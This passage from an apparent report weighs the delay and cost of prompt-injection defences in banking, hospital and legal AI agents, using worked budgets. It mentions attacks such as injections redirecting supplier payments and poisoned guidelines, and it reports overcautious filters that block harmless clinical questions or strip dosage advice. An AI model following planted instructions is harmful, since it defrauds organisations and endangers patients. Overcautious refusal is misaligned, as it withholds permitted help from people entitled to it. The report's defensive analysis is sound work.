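These figures measure only how much later the answer finishes. The main drawback of the single check, which they leave out, is that the user sees nothing until the end. With the overlapping design, a model that writes 40 tokens a second would show its first ten-token piece about 0.29 seconds after it starts writing.

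Running a check while the model writes hides the delay only if the check is faster than the model. For checks on every token, *Predict, Don't React* (2026) uses the ratio of the time for one decision to the time the model takes to write one token. If this ratio is below 1, the verdict arrives before the next token. A hospital that upgrades to a faster model may therefore make its existing check the bottleneck.

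Checking an answer in pieces also makes mistakes more likely. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) points out that a detector trained on complete answers is worse at judging fragments, so it tends to stop harmful answers late. SentGuard, a detector trained on partial answers, caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences, but it also flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point. Those tests used harmful content, not prompt injection.

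A check on a single piece of the output cannot find an omission. A missing allergy is evident only when the summary is complete, and software can confirm that a contract review covers every clause only after the review is finished.

Streaming doesn't help with tool calls either, because software can't check or run an incomplete payment instruction. In OpenAI's agent software, input checks run alongside the model by default. This saves time, but the agent may already have used a tool by the time a check flags a problem. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* adds that input checks cover only the first agent in a chain, and output checks cover only the agent that gives the final answer. It recommends putting a check beside the tool that acts. If the payment tool waits for every check to finish, the agent can keep working on harmless steps in the meantime.

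### Ways to save time

If a check rejects an attack at the start, the main model doesn't have to run. Liu, in *Quantifying the Safety Tax*, tested this in March 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails. Typed attacks took 1,638 milliseconds with the guardrails and 1,756 without them. Harmless requests took about 600 to 960 milliseconds longer with the guardrails. Since nearly all of a bank's requests are harmless, the time saved by blocking attacks early would barely offset this delay.

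The software cut successful indirect injections from 28.9% to 10.5%, which is the better reason to accept the delay. Its median delay across all requests was 443 milliseconds, a difference that was not statistically significant. Liu left 40 seconds between requests, so a busy service might be slower.

**Starting the model before the check finishes.** Pan, in *The Guardrail Tax*, suggests running the input check and the main model at the same time, then discarding the answer if the input fails the check. This wastes some computing on blocked requests. The method is safe only if the software holds back the answer and all tool calls until the check finishes.

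**Storing verdicts.** A hospital can screen a guideline once, when it enters the library, and store the verdict instead of repeating the check each time a doctor asks a question. The software has to screen the document again whenever someone edits it, and should do so when the hospital gets a better detector. Because the check runs before anyone asks a question, it can't take the question into account and would not have caught the Bunq attack.

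A bank can store its answer about branch opening hours and reuse it without running the model or the checks again. It can't do this with an account balance. If an injection has influenced a stored answer, everyone who asks the same question will get that answer.

Users may also rate an instant answer lower. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. For repeated questions, the site chose at random between a fresh answer and a stored one, which usually appeared in a fraction of a second. Excluding ties, the same text won 57% of votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters more often called the instant version superficial or incorrect.

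When software holds back an answer until it has checked all of it, the answer also tends to appear all at once. The penalty may be different because the answer comes after a wait, but an operator could test whether people respond better when the checked text appears gradually.

**Using smaller models.** Replacing a cloud judge with a small classifier usually saves a second or more per check, but more attacks get through.

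Suppose a 50-millisecond classifier reads every request and sends the 5% it rates riskiest to a judge model that takes 1.5 seconds. The average delay is 50 + 0.05 × 1,500 = 125 milliseconds, but the requests sent to the judge model wait 1.55 seconds.

The software can instead trigger the slow check when the agent tries to take a serious action, such as issuing a refund. This trigger is harder to evade than a classifier because ordinary software can recognise a refund however an attacker disguises the text. It protects less against harm from steps that look minor, such as writing a summary that leaves out a clause.

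### A budget for a bank chat

Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant to explain last month's payments. The model writes 80 tokens a second, its answer is 200 tokens long, and the first sentence takes up 20 of them. These times are illustrative, though the check times are close to measured ones:

| Stage | No checks | Checking each sentence | Checking the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the payments, while a classifier checks the question | 200 ms | 200 ms | 200 ms |
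| Screen the payment descriptions | – | 75 ms | 75 ms |
| Wait for the model to start writing | 600 ms | 600 ms | 600 ms |
| Wait for enough text to check | – | 250 ms | 2,500 ms |
| Check that text | – | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| **First words on the screen** | **800 ms** | **1,165 ms** | **3,415 ms** |

The question check adds no waiting time because it finishes before the payments arrive, and fetching them takes 200 milliseconds with or without checks. Holding back the text causes the entire gap between the last two columns, so a faster classifier would hardly narrow it. If the bank replaced the final 40-millisecond check with a cloud judge that takes 1.5 seconds, the customer would wait 4.9 seconds for the first words.

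For a question about the balance, the bank can leave the payment descriptions out, which also saves the 75 milliseconds.

### A budget for an invoice agent

The hospital's invoice assistant might need ten steps to read an invoice, find the order and draft a payment. If the model takes 2 seconds per step and the tool takes 0.3, the task takes 23 seconds without checks.

| Checks | Added time | Total |
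|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules (15 ms) and a classifier (75 ms) at every step | 0.9 s | 23.9 s |
| The same, plus one judge (1.5 s) before the payment | 2.4 s | 25.4 s |
| The same rules and classifier, plus a judge at every step | 15.9 s | 38.9 s |

Slow calls are a stronger reason not to use a judge at every step. Maiorano's cloud judge took 4.7 seconds or more for about 5% of requests. If slow calls occur independently, about 40% of tasks that call the judge ten times will have at least one delay that long.

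The time budget also needs to include false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of tool results, nearly 10% of harmless ten-step tasks will trigger an alarm. If a clerk spends two minutes on each alarm, that adds an average of about 11 seconds per task, so the office would gain more by reducing false alarms than by buying a faster classifier.

### What people think of a wait

Research on waiting for computers dates from the 1960s and produced three widely quoted rules of thumb. A response feels immediate if it arrives within about 0.1 seconds, a delay of up to 1 second doesn't interrupt the user's train of thought, and a delay of more than 10 seconds risks losing the user's attention. These rules come from an era when programs were predictable and users knew what to expect when they opened a file. Someone who asks a language model for advice may reasonably expect it to need time.

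In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception* (2026), Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues tested how people judge such waits. They gave 240 Americans three writing or advice tasks and an assistant based on GPT-4o. Each person waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of every answer, and the text then appeared at the same speed for everyone.

| | 2 seconds | 9 seconds | 20 seconds |
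|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed a delay, writing tasks | 29.3% | 60.5% | 80.0% |
| Noticed a delay, advice tasks | 23.7% | 73.0% | 82.9% |
| Thoughtfulness of the answers, out of 7 | 5.76 | 6.09 | 6.11 |

People who waited longer rated the answers as more thoughtful. They also rated answers as more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. Ratings of trust and workload did not differ significantly. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 45% said it had little or no effect on them, and 31% took it as a sign that the assistant was thinking. Only 7% mentioned frustration or similar feelings, although complaints became more common as the wait grew.

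A bank shouldn't add delays because of these ratings. The differences were about a third of a point, and the participants had been paid to finish. On compar:IA, where visitors asked their own questions, Chen and colleagues found that answers slowed by congestion gained no detectable benefit in votes. The two studies measured different waits, since Tan and colleagues delayed only the first word, while congestion lengthened the time until the last word.

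People accept much less waiting from voice assistants. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 54 people at a university talked to nine characters in virtual reality, such as a hotel receptionist and a shop manager. The characters took 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds to reply. Afterwards, 31 people chose a character with the shortest delay as their favourite, and 33 chose one with the longest delay as their least favourite.

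Some characters filled the silence with a thinking gesture and a phrase such as "Hmm, let's see". This made replies seem quicker when the delay was 4 or 6.5 seconds but didn't significantly improve people's other opinions of the character. A loading symbol with a sound had no significant effect. The participants were 22 years old on average and played through invented scenes, so a worried patient on the telephone might react differently.

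### Whether people leave, and how well they work

People can rate a slow answer highly and still ask fewer questions. Chen and colleagues examined 324,029 compar:IA conversations in which the delay varied with congestion. Visitors asked a second question in 23.1% of those conversations, and doubling the wait lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points.

Most of the loss came from the slowest fifth of conversations. The share of conversations that continued was about the same for median waits of 10 seconds, the fastest tenth, and about 40 seconds. Compared with the fastest tenth, it was 0.9 points lower at a median of 55 seconds and 3.6 points lower at 111 seconds. This suggests that a one-second check would drive away few users of a similar site, but a chain of checks that turned a 40-second wait into two minutes might drive away more.

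The same researchers analysed about 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a free service whose users agreed to share their conversations. Replies were faster there, with a median of 6 seconds, and even small delays were associated with fewer follow-up messages. After the researchers adjusted for the type of exchange, users were 1.4 percentage points less likely to continue after replies in the second-fastest tenth than after those in the fastest tenth, and 2.2 percentage points less likely after those in the slowest tenth. People used to quick replies may notice smaller delays.

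Continuing a conversation is only a rough measure of patience, because a user may stop when the answer gave them what they needed. The compar:IA data also contain only completed answers, so they can't show how many people left while waiting. A bank could measure this directly by recording how often customers close the chat before the first word appears.

Willingness to wait and satisfaction don't measure how well people work. Tan and colleagues found that the delay did not significantly change how often participants sent, edited or copied text, but the researchers did not grade the finished work. They cite an older experiment in which an extra half-second per action led people to explore data less thoroughly and make fewer observations. They also cite research in which a well-placed pause made people less likely to accept wrong AI advice. The effect of a delay may depend on whether it interrupts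 people's reasoning or gives them time to think.

These experiments don't show how long a doctor or nurse will wait for clinical software, because the participants were online workers, university volunteers and visitors to public chatbots, with no patients waiting. The Shanghai hospital's 30 seconds for a pharmacist to review a prescription is a real clinical time limit, but the hospital set it, and the study did not test how long doctors would wait. A hospital should therefore measure how long its own staff wait for the assistant during their work, and how often they give up and open the record themselves.

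### Deadlines set by the work

In a spoken conversation, people usually reply to each other in less than a second, and a silence of more than four seconds can seem like a breakdown. Maslych and colleagues' system needed about 1.5 seconds to recognise speech, write a reply and turn it into sound, which leaves about 2.5 seconds for protection before the silence reaches four seconds. A sentence classifier fits easily within that time. A cloud judge also fits at its average of 1.5 seconds, but not in its slow cases, which take 4.7 seconds. The check has to finish before the assistant speaks, because the caller may act on a wrong instruction as soon as they hear it.

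In urgent care, the delay that matters is the time until treatment begins. American stroke guidelines set a target of giving clot-dissolving treatment within 60 minutes of the patient's arrival. A two-second check on a referral letter takes up a negligible part of that hour, but a false alarm that sends the letter to an unattended review queue could take up the whole hour. If a check flags the letter or doesn't respond within a few seconds, the software should immediately show the original to a clinician, with a warning that the assistant has not summarised it. Where even seconds matter, as in a cardiac arrest, staff shouldn't have to wait for a language model.

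### Ten seconds for an instant payment in the EU

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires banks that offer ordinary euro transfers to offer instant ones too. The law firm Loyens & Loeff explains that the recipient's bank must make the money available within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order. If the payer's bank gets no confirmation within that time, it must immediately restore the payer's account, according to CMS's *Publication in the Official Journal of the European Union of the Regulation*.

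Ten seconds is enough for fixed rules and a classifier, but not for a careful human decision. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median approval took 33 seconds with the best screen. Any check that takes longer than ten seconds therefore has to happen before the bank receives the order, which is when the time limit starts. Until then, the hospital's accounts office can hold a drafted payment, for example until the evening.

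The regulation requires one important check before the deadline starts. The payer's bank must check that the recipient's name matches the account number before it lets the payer authorise the transfer. If an injection had replaced a supplier's account number but kept the supplier's name, this check should reveal the mismatch, but it wouldn't help if the payer ignored the warning. Businesses can opt out of the check when they submit payments in batches, but this would be unwise for an office that uses an invoice agent.

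To enforce sanctions, banks used to compare both parties to each transfer with lists of sanctioned people. Most alarms were false, but staff couldn't investigate them before the deadline for instant payments, so banks rejected the flagged payments. For the EU's asset-freezing sanctions, banks must now check their customers at least once a day instead of screening each instant transfer. A bank can similarly reduce the delay from injection defences by verifying regular suppliers' accounts in advance, so that it only has to make a quick comparison at the time of payment.

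### The British power to hold a suspicious payment

British law allows more time for suspicious payments. Money must usually reach the recipient's account by the end of the business day after the order, according to *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* by the Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the government's impact assessments. Since 30 October 2024, the payer's bank has been able to delay certain payments beyond this deadline if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer.

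The bank must establish those grounds by the end of the first business day after the order. It can then hold the payment for up to three more business days, according to Financial Institutions News' *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024). A suspicious order placed on Monday could wait until Friday. The hold must last no longer than the bank needs to decide whether to make the payment, for example by contacting the customer. The bank must also tell the customer about the delay.

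A payment that an injection has redirected to a criminal seems to fit this description, since the dishonesty comes from a third party. But a bank can't use the power to hold every payment that an agent prepares. An alarm from a screening model probably wouldn't justify a hold by itself if nearly all the model's alarms are false. The bank would have much stronger grounds if it found a planted instruction in the agent's records, or if the supplier didn't recognise a new account number.

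### Document review overnight

A law firm that reviews documents overnight has the most time for checks. Suppose a judge model spends 1.5 seconds on each of 300,000 documents. The checks would take 125 hours if run one after another, but less than ten hours if 13 ran at once. Nobody is waiting for the answers overnight, so the firm doesn't need to stream them. It can check each answer once it is complete and repeat doubtful ones.

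The limit is the time that lawyers need to review the flagged documents the next morning. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of the documents, they will have 3,000 false alarms to review, which would take 100 hours at two minutes each.

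## Weighing protection against delay

Papers on defences often claim that people in high-stakes work should accept some extra delay. A wrong drug or a stolen payment does far more harm than a delay of a few seconds, but the check slows every request, while very few carry an attack, and it may also block harmless work.

### Who makes the claim, and what they measured

In *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable*, Singh, Pahuja and colleagues (2026) describe a defence in which a language model inspects the work at up to five points, from the user's question to the final answer, and keeps a running note of anything suspicious. Across 43,774 test attacks, the defence cut the success rate by an average factor of 6.5. The average response time rose from 2.59 to 8.64 seconds, which the researchers consider acceptable where security matters. They timed it on 100 general-knowledge questions and did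 not measure users' reactions or losses. Against attacks that trick an agent into choosing the wrong tool, which a bank has particular reason to fear, the success rate fell only from 82.1% to 63.5%, so the bank would get much weaker protection for the same delay.

In *CareGuardAI*, Nasarian, Neog and colleagues (2026) present a chatbot for patients that guards against unsafe advice and invented facts, though not specifically against prompt injection. It takes an average of 13.8 seconds to write and check an answer, which they describe as feasible for deployment. They tested it on 1,116 benchmark questions, without patients or clinicians, and used the system's own graders to determine which answers were fit to release. They acknowledge that the chatbot has a drawback besides delay, since it may send people with minor problems to a doctor. In one example, a parent asks what to give a child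 with a temperature of 101°F (38.3°C), and the checked answer replaces the doses with advice to consult a professional.

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) calls a filter's delay of less than a second negligible because complex systems already take seconds or minutes to answer. This compares the added delay only with the existing response time. By that reasoning, operators may add more delay to systems that are already slower.

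tianpan.co's *Prompt Injection Detection at 100,000 Requests Per Day* (2026) adds a sensible condition. It recommends judge models for high-stakes decisions "where you can absorb latency and cost". An emergency department makes high-stakes decisions all day and often can't absorb the latency.

How much delay is acceptable may depend more on the kind of work than on the stakes. *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026) judges a 95th percentile latency of 14 seconds "disqualifying" for interactive legal search but "immaterial" for unattended review. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) asked agent developers for the longest delay they could allow. The most common answer was minutes, followed by seconds, and 17% had set no limit. Some said that an agent taking five minutes is still more than ten times as fast as a colleague, especially where staff are short. Developers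 of voice systems, however, named latency as their biggest problem. These answers are better evidence of what delay is tolerable than a benchmark timing, but they come from developers and do not account for the losses that a security check prevents.

### A rule for deciding

An operator can compare a check's benefits and costs for an average request. The check pays if

p × r × L > d × c + (1 − p) × f × b + m

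The left side is the expected loss that the check prevents. The right side adds up the cost of waiting, the cost of false alarms and the cost of running the check. These values are illustrative, except that m is the price of Maiorano's cloud judge:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a request carries an attack that would work without the check | 1 in 100,000 |
| r | Share of those attacks that the check stops | 80% |
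| L | Loss from one successful attack | $50,000 |
| d | Added delay | 0.5 seconds |
| c | Cost of one second of waiting | 4.17 cents (a clinician at $150 an hour) |
| f | False positive rate | 1% or 16% |
| b | Cost of wrongly blocking a harmless request | $2 |
| m | Running cost per request | 1.25 cents |

The result per request is:

| | f = 1% | f = 16% |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented | 40.00 cents | 40.00 cents |
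| Waiting | 2.08 cents | 2.08 cents |
| False alarms | 2.00 cents | 32.00 cents |
| Running cost | 1.25 cents | 1.25 cents |
| **Net gain** | **34.67 cents** | **4.67 cents** |

The check saves more than it costs in both cases, but at a 16% false-alarm rate, the false alarms cost 15 times as much as the waiting and use up four-fifths of the benefit. The $2 assumed for each false alarm covers only 48 seconds of the clinician's time. If each false alarm takes two minutes, b rises to $5, and the check with the 16% rate costs 83 cents to prevent 40 cents of loss. With a 1% rate, it still saves more than it costs.

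With b at $2, each percentage point of false alarms costs as much as 0.48 seconds of waiting on every request, so a slower check that raises fewer false alarms can be the better choice. Maiorano's judge, for example, had no false alarms at its more permissive setting, down from 16.2%, but it took about 0.2 seconds longer and missed 2.4% of attacks. With the values in the table, the extra waiting and missed attacks would cost about 2 cents per request, and the avoided false alarms would save 32 cents.

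Medical filters can have false positive rates between those two examples. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested three filters on 1,000 harmless clinical questions, and the filters wrongly blocked 3.8%, 5.3% and 7.4% of them. At $2 each, those errors would cost roughly four to seven times as much as half a second of waiting. These filters detect harmful requests, not injections, so a hospital would still have to measure the false positive rate of its own injection screen.

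The rates also depend on the model being protected. In MPIB, the medical benchmark, Lee and colleagues warn that a guardrail may suit one model but cause problems for another that already refuses too many borderline questions. Zhang and colleagues tested PriorityGoal, a jailbreak defence that relies on safety instructions in the prompt. It cut the share of unsafe requests that DeepSeek accepted from 18.1% to 7.5%, but raised Llama's share from 7.5% to 25.6%.

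For a second check, r should count only attacks that the first check misses. If the first stops 80% of attacks and the second stops half the rest, the second prevents 5 cents of loss per request. At the same price and delay, with a 1% false positive rate, it would cost 5.33 cents per request, more than the loss it prevents.

### Work that the agent no longer finishes

A defence can also make an agent fail at a harmless task without raising an alarm. In tests by Kim and colleagues, an undefended agent running on Gemini 3 Pro completed 92.8% of harmless tasks. The table below combines their completion rates and relative running times with the assumptions that a task normally takes 20 seconds and that an employee needs five minutes to do a failed task by hand.

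| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Added waiting per task | Added manual work per task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor | 86.6% | 4.4 s | 18.5 s | 22.9 s |
| PromptArmor | 77.3% | 15.6 s | 46.4 s | 62.0 s |
| PIGuard | 65.0% | 1.2 s | 83.5 s | 84.7 s |
| DRIFT | 81.1% | 96.4 s | 35.2 s | 131.6 s |

PIGuard adds the least delay, but it does worse overall than two much slower defences once failed tasks are counted. CausalArmor's lead is less certain than the general pattern, because the researchers who reported it built the system themselves and it did worse in a rival team's test.

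An operator should add this lost work to the right side of the rule, along with the text that a model drops without warning, which Hermon and colleagues measured. The loss from dropped text is hard to estimate because most omissions go unnoticed.

### Where the estimates break down

Attackers choose p, and one who finds a profitable method can raise it overnight. A year with no detected attacks may mean that nobody attacked or that nobody noticed. It is therefore safer to calculate the rate at which the check breaks even and compare it with what a determined person could achieve. With the values above and b at $2, a check with a 1% false positive rate is worth running if more than one request in 750,000 carries a working attack. With a 16% false positive rate, the threshold rises to about one in 113,000. An attacker could clearly exceed that rate at a bank like Bunq, where a planted transfer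 costs two cents.

A check may also discourage attacks, a benefit the rule doesn't count. Suppose a criminal pays 2 cents per attempt and gains €500 from each success. If one attempt in 1,000 works, each attempt brings in 50 cents on average. If a check cuts the success rate to one in 100,000, each attempt brings in half a cent on average, and the campaign loses money.

Attackers adapt to the check, so r, the share of attacks it stops, has to be measured in tests where the attackers can adapt too. If r is really 5% instead of 80%, the check prevents only 2.5 cents of loss per request and costs more than it saves, even with few false alarms.

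The rule also relies on average losses, so it can understate the danger of many losses at once. A poisoned guideline that harmed 400 patients at $50,000 each would cost $20 million, which might bankrupt a small clinic even if such events are rare. An organisation should first cap its largest possible loss, for example with a daily limit on payments, and then use the rule to choose among further checks.

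Some harms have no agreed price. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when judging safety measures. If L is $13 million, the check in the example prevents $104 of loss per request, which would justify almost any delay. Anyone who uses such a figure also has to apply it to deaths caused by the delay.

It is even harder to put a price on a leak of privileged advice, because the harm depends on what the opponent does with it. The law firm gains from a faster tool, but the client bears most of the loss from a leak. The calculation should include the full losses to patients and clients, whoever pays for the software.

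The rule is only for choosing among arrangements that already meet the organisation's legal and professional duties. A hospital, for example, can't leave records unprotected even if the benefit of faster responses outweighs the expected harm.

### The case for speed

The evidence that slow care harms patients is much stronger than the evidence that they can tolerate slow software. In a 2022 study of more than five million emergency admissions in England, Jones and colleagues reported about one extra death for every 82 patients whose move to a ward was delayed to between six and eight hours after arrival. Meretoja and colleagues estimated in 2014 that each minute saved before clot-dissolving treatment for stroke gives the patient an average of 1.8 more days of healthy life.

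Those studies concern minutes and hours, so they do not show that a half-second check harms anyone. But the stroke estimate allows a comparison that needs no dollar values. Suppose treatment has to wait for the assistant, a successful attack costs the patient ten years of healthy life, and p and r are as before:

| Effect of the check | Average healthy life per patient |
|---|---|
| Attacks stopped | 42 minutes gained |
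| Half a second of waiting | 22 minutes lost |
| False alarms in 1% of cases, each holding up treatment for 10 minutes | 4.3 hours lost |

The check is worth its half-second only if a false alarm does not hold up treatment.

Staff may also turn to tools that their organisation has not approved if the approved software is slow or obstructive. Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,006 British family doctors in 2024, and a fifth said they used generative AI in their clinical work. In a survey of American health workers that Wolters Kluwer published in January 2026, more than 40% knew of colleagues who used unapproved AI tools, and nearly 20% had used one themselves. A leading reason for using them was to work faster. Wolters Kluwer sells approved software to hospitals, so it benefits from concern about unapproved tools.

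These surveys show that staff use such tools and that speed attracts them, but not how many people would switch if an approved assistant became one second slower, or ten. If a tenth of requests moved to a tool with no protection, a check that stops 80% of attacks would stop only 72% overall. The loss of confidentiality could be worse, because every record a doctor pastes into an outside chatbot leaves the hospital even without an attack. A hospital that adds a slow check should therefore monitor whether use of its own assistant falls.

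### An emergency-department assistant

Suppose a doctor in an emergency department asks an AI assistant to summarise a referral letter and the patient's record. The assistant can't order drugs or edit the record, so a prompt injection can do harm only through what the doctor reads. Waiting for the summary takes up the doctor's valuable time, and the patient may be getting worse.

A fast classifier on the hospital's own server, with a judge for unclear cases, suits this use best. In *Multi-Tier Edge Triage*, Broyde and Joshi (2026) tested this design with a classifier that takes 39 milliseconds. The software passes texts with low risk scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to a cloud judge that takes 569 milliseconds. Depending on the thresholds, 0.6% to 3.6% of harmless texts went to the judge, so the average check on a harmless text would take 42 to 60 milliseconds. The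 system blocked none of 500 harmless texts and missed three to six of 500 violations.

Blocking the clearest cases without sending them to the judge made the system more accurate as well as faster. When the software sent every text above a single threshold to the judge, the judge reversed some of the classifier's correct alarms. The system then missed 16 violations, compared with nine for the classifier alone.

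These were breaches of a clinic's rules on privacy, diagnosis, tone and plain language, mostly in synthetic text. The researchers did not test injections. Training on the clinic's rules greatly improved the classifier, which had previously flagged 7.2% of harmless texts and missed 19.2% of violations. A hospital would have to train the classifier on its own letters, with realistic injections added, and then test it against adaptive attacks.

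A pipeline as slow as Nasarian and colleagues' would be a poor choice here. If an unchecked answer takes three seconds, the checks add 10.8 seconds, which cost 45 cents of the doctor's time. That is more than the 40 cents of loss prevented in the worked example. The hospital can run slower checks on guidelines when it adds them to its library, while no patient is waiting.

If the classifier blocks a letter, or the judge doesn't respond within a second, the doctor should get the original letter instead of a summary. The summary should also state who wrote each diagnosis or recommendation, since a forged specialist's opinion may well get past both models.

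### An agent that sends payments

An agent that pays suppliers can use slower checks, because nobody has to wait at a screen while it works and a payment to a criminal may be impossible to recover. The first protection should still be a fixed rule that the agent may pay only accounts in the supplier register. Checking the register takes milliseconds and does not flag payments to registered suppliers whose details have not changed.

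Other checks can depend on what the agent is about to do. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) recommends checking low-risk actions, such as reading a file, with a fast filter, and checking deletions, outside connections and transactions with a language model. The quickest language model in its tests took about 490 milliseconds. With this arrangement, the invoice agent would wait for the language model only before releasing money.

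Human approval costs much more. Suppose one payment in 10,000 carries a working attack, a clerk costs $40 an hour, and a wrongly refused payment takes five minutes to sort out. With the best screen in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took 33 seconds per request, stopped 76% of forbidden requests and refused 14% of legitimate ones. At those rates, approval costs 83 cents per payment, including 47 cents for wrong refusals. Approval saves money only if a successful attack would cost more than about $11,000.

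The result changes if the clerk checks only payments to new or changed accounts. If these make up 2% of payments and include nearly all the attacks, about one in 200 of them carries an attack, and approval is worth its cost when an attack would lose more than about $220. The office should therefore confirm every new or changed account by calling the supplier on a number it already holds, and let routine payments go out within a daily limit. A person should also approve any payment too large for the organisation to lose.

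Limiting approvals also saves more time than a faster judge would. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) models the average time in regulated finance as the agent's own time plus the share of cases reviewed multiplied by the wait for a reviewer, but gives no measured values. If the agent takes 25 seconds, the reviewer takes two hours to respond and 2% of payments need review, the average is 169 seconds. Halving the agent's time would save 12.5 seconds, while halving the number of reviews would save 72 seconds.

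### Overnight contract review

Suppose a law firm has to review 2,000 contracts overnight before its client buys a company. Nobody is waiting at a screen, so delay hardly matters as long as the review finishes by the morning deadline. False alarms and missed clauses matter most.

This changes the choice between the two models that Wang and colleagues used as judges, GPT-4.1-mini (about 1.7 seconds, 14.5% of harmless inputs flagged) and GPT-5-mini (about 13.4 seconds, fewer than 0.1%). If those rates applied to the contracts, and a lawyer at $300 an hour spent ten minutes on each alarm, the results would be:

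| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Checking time, one contract after another | 57 minutes | 7.4 hours |
| Checking time, ten at once | 6 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Harmless contracts flagged | 290 | Fewer than 2 |
| Cost of lawyers' time on false alarms | $14,500 | Less than $100 |

The firm should choose the slower model. Real contracts are longer than the test inputs and full of sentences that read like commands, so response times and false alarm rates would probably be higher than in the tests. The firm should try both models on old contracts first.

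A judge model that checks for commands may still pass a planted statement that a clause is standard wording. The firm can use the spare hours to check every clause against its own template and the visible page. It can also run the review twice with different models and have a lawyer read the clauses where the results differ. In the morning, a lawyer should read the most valuable clauses in full, such as the limits on liability, regardless of the models' output.

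Confidential advice needs protection that does not depend on detecting an attack. SC Media describes a platform that serves law firms on opposite sides of the same deal and keeps their data apart through its architecture. Its designer, Raj Sonani of LexisNexis, argues that input filters are also necessary but that only separation limits the damage once an attack gets through. Sonani has an interest in the design, but his argument is sound. A firm can keep its own advice away from the tool that reads the other side's contracts, even if a lawyer must then combine the two by hand.
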